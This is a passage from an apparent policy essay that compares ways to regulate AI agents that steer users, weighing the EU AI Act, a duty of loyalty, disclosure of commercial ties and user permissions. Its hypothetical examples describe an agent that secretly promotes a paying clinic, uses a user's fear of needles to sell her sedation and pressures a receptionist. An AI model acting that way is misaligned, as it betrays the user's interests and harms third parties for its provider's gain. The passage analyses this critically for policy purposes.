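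The fourth condition excludes most of what might happen to Ana. If a hidden commission leads her to a dentist who is worth $15 less to her, the harm is hardly significant. A company that did this to a million people would take $15 million of value from them. The guidelines count scale and cumulative effects, but according to FPF, the effect on each individual also has to be significant. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Fear of needles isn't on that list, though the general ban can cover other vulnerabilities.

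The guidelines do not prohibit "lawful persuasion." According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to count as this if it works transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. A clear influence permission could help a company show that its reminders were lawful, as long as the agent kept to it.

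Unlike Ana's consent, a ban protects the receptionist, who agreed to nothing, and sets a minimum standard that a company can't remove with an "Allow" button. But it is meant for serious abuse and does little about ordinary steering.

### Loyalty and disclosure

A duty of loyalty would go further. The law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because people have to trust them with information they can't protect on their own. He calls these companies "information fiduciaries" and thinks they should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea into a duty of loyalty for privacy law, which would bar a company from using people's data or designing its products in ways that conflict with users' best interests.

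Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, apply this to agents. They don't think existing US law would impose the duty, because software can't be an agent in the legal sense and users don't control the companies behind it closely enough. They want Congress to impose it on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have to:

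- disclose commercial relationships that could affect what the agent does
- not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially hurt the users' interests
- use data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else
- get her explicit agreement before certain high-stakes actions.

Under the second duty, the company would be at fault for moving Harbor Dental up the list against Ana's interests, even if she had never opened the settings. Under the third, it couldn't use her fear of needles to sell her sedation. The main advantage of loyalty over consent is that the company has to avoid conflicts of interest even when Ana doesn't know about them and so can't refuse them.

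The proposal has gaps, though. The duty covers only what the user delegated, so it might not cover an unrequested suggestion that Ana visit a sleep clinic. Loyalty to Ana also doesn't protect the receptionist, and could make things worse for her if the company thinks it owes Ana its best effort to get the slot. Lawyers face the same conflict, so their professional rules forbid them to lie to other people on a client's behalf, and a duty for agents would need a similar rule.

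Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to Balkin in 2019. They doubted that a company that depends on advertising could be loyal to its users while also owing duties to its shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health care and finance already manage such conflicts. Their reply is stronger for an agent that people pay for than for one that earns commissions, because a subscriber's interests are at least closer to the company's.

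Breaches of a duty of loyalty are also no easier to detect than breaches of a permission. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't observe this kind of steering and that each usually loses too little to sue over, so lawsuits alone won't stop it. They propose that companies report serious incidents, such as large financial losses, to the FTC. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft, the AI AGENT Act, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment.

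Disclosing commercial ties is the mildest of these alternatives. The FTC's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosing connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation, and in principle they should apply to agents. If Ana learns that Harbor Dental pays for bookings, she can discount the agent's praise or ask for a list without it. But a label doesn't show her the clinics the agent left out. In the e-book experiment described earlier, labels and a warning also did little to make a chatbot less persuasive. And if the agent books the dentist by itself, Ana won't read the label until after the appointment is made.

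The table shows how the four approaches would deal with the three cases:

| | A paying clinic comes first | An unrequested health suggestion | Pressure on the receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence permission | Forbidden if payment moved it up, but hard to detect | Ana decides in advance | Limits the agent, but can't consent for the receptionist |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably too little harm | Lawful unless manipulative and seriously harmful | Covers her too, but probably too little harm |
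| Duty of loyalty | Forbidden if it materially hurts Ana | May fall outside the duty | Could encourage it |
| Disclosure of commercial ties | Ana learns of the payment | Helps only if someone profits | Doesn't help |

Only the permission lets people choose how much influence they want. Ana may like daily reminders that her neighbor would find unbearable, and no law can set the right number for both. Hardly anyone wants an agent that lies to them or secretly takes money to steer them, so the law could prohibit both for everyone. Ana would then only have to decide matters such as subject, initiative, frequency and duration, and she could cover most of them in her request: "Find me a dentist for next week, and message me only when one replies."
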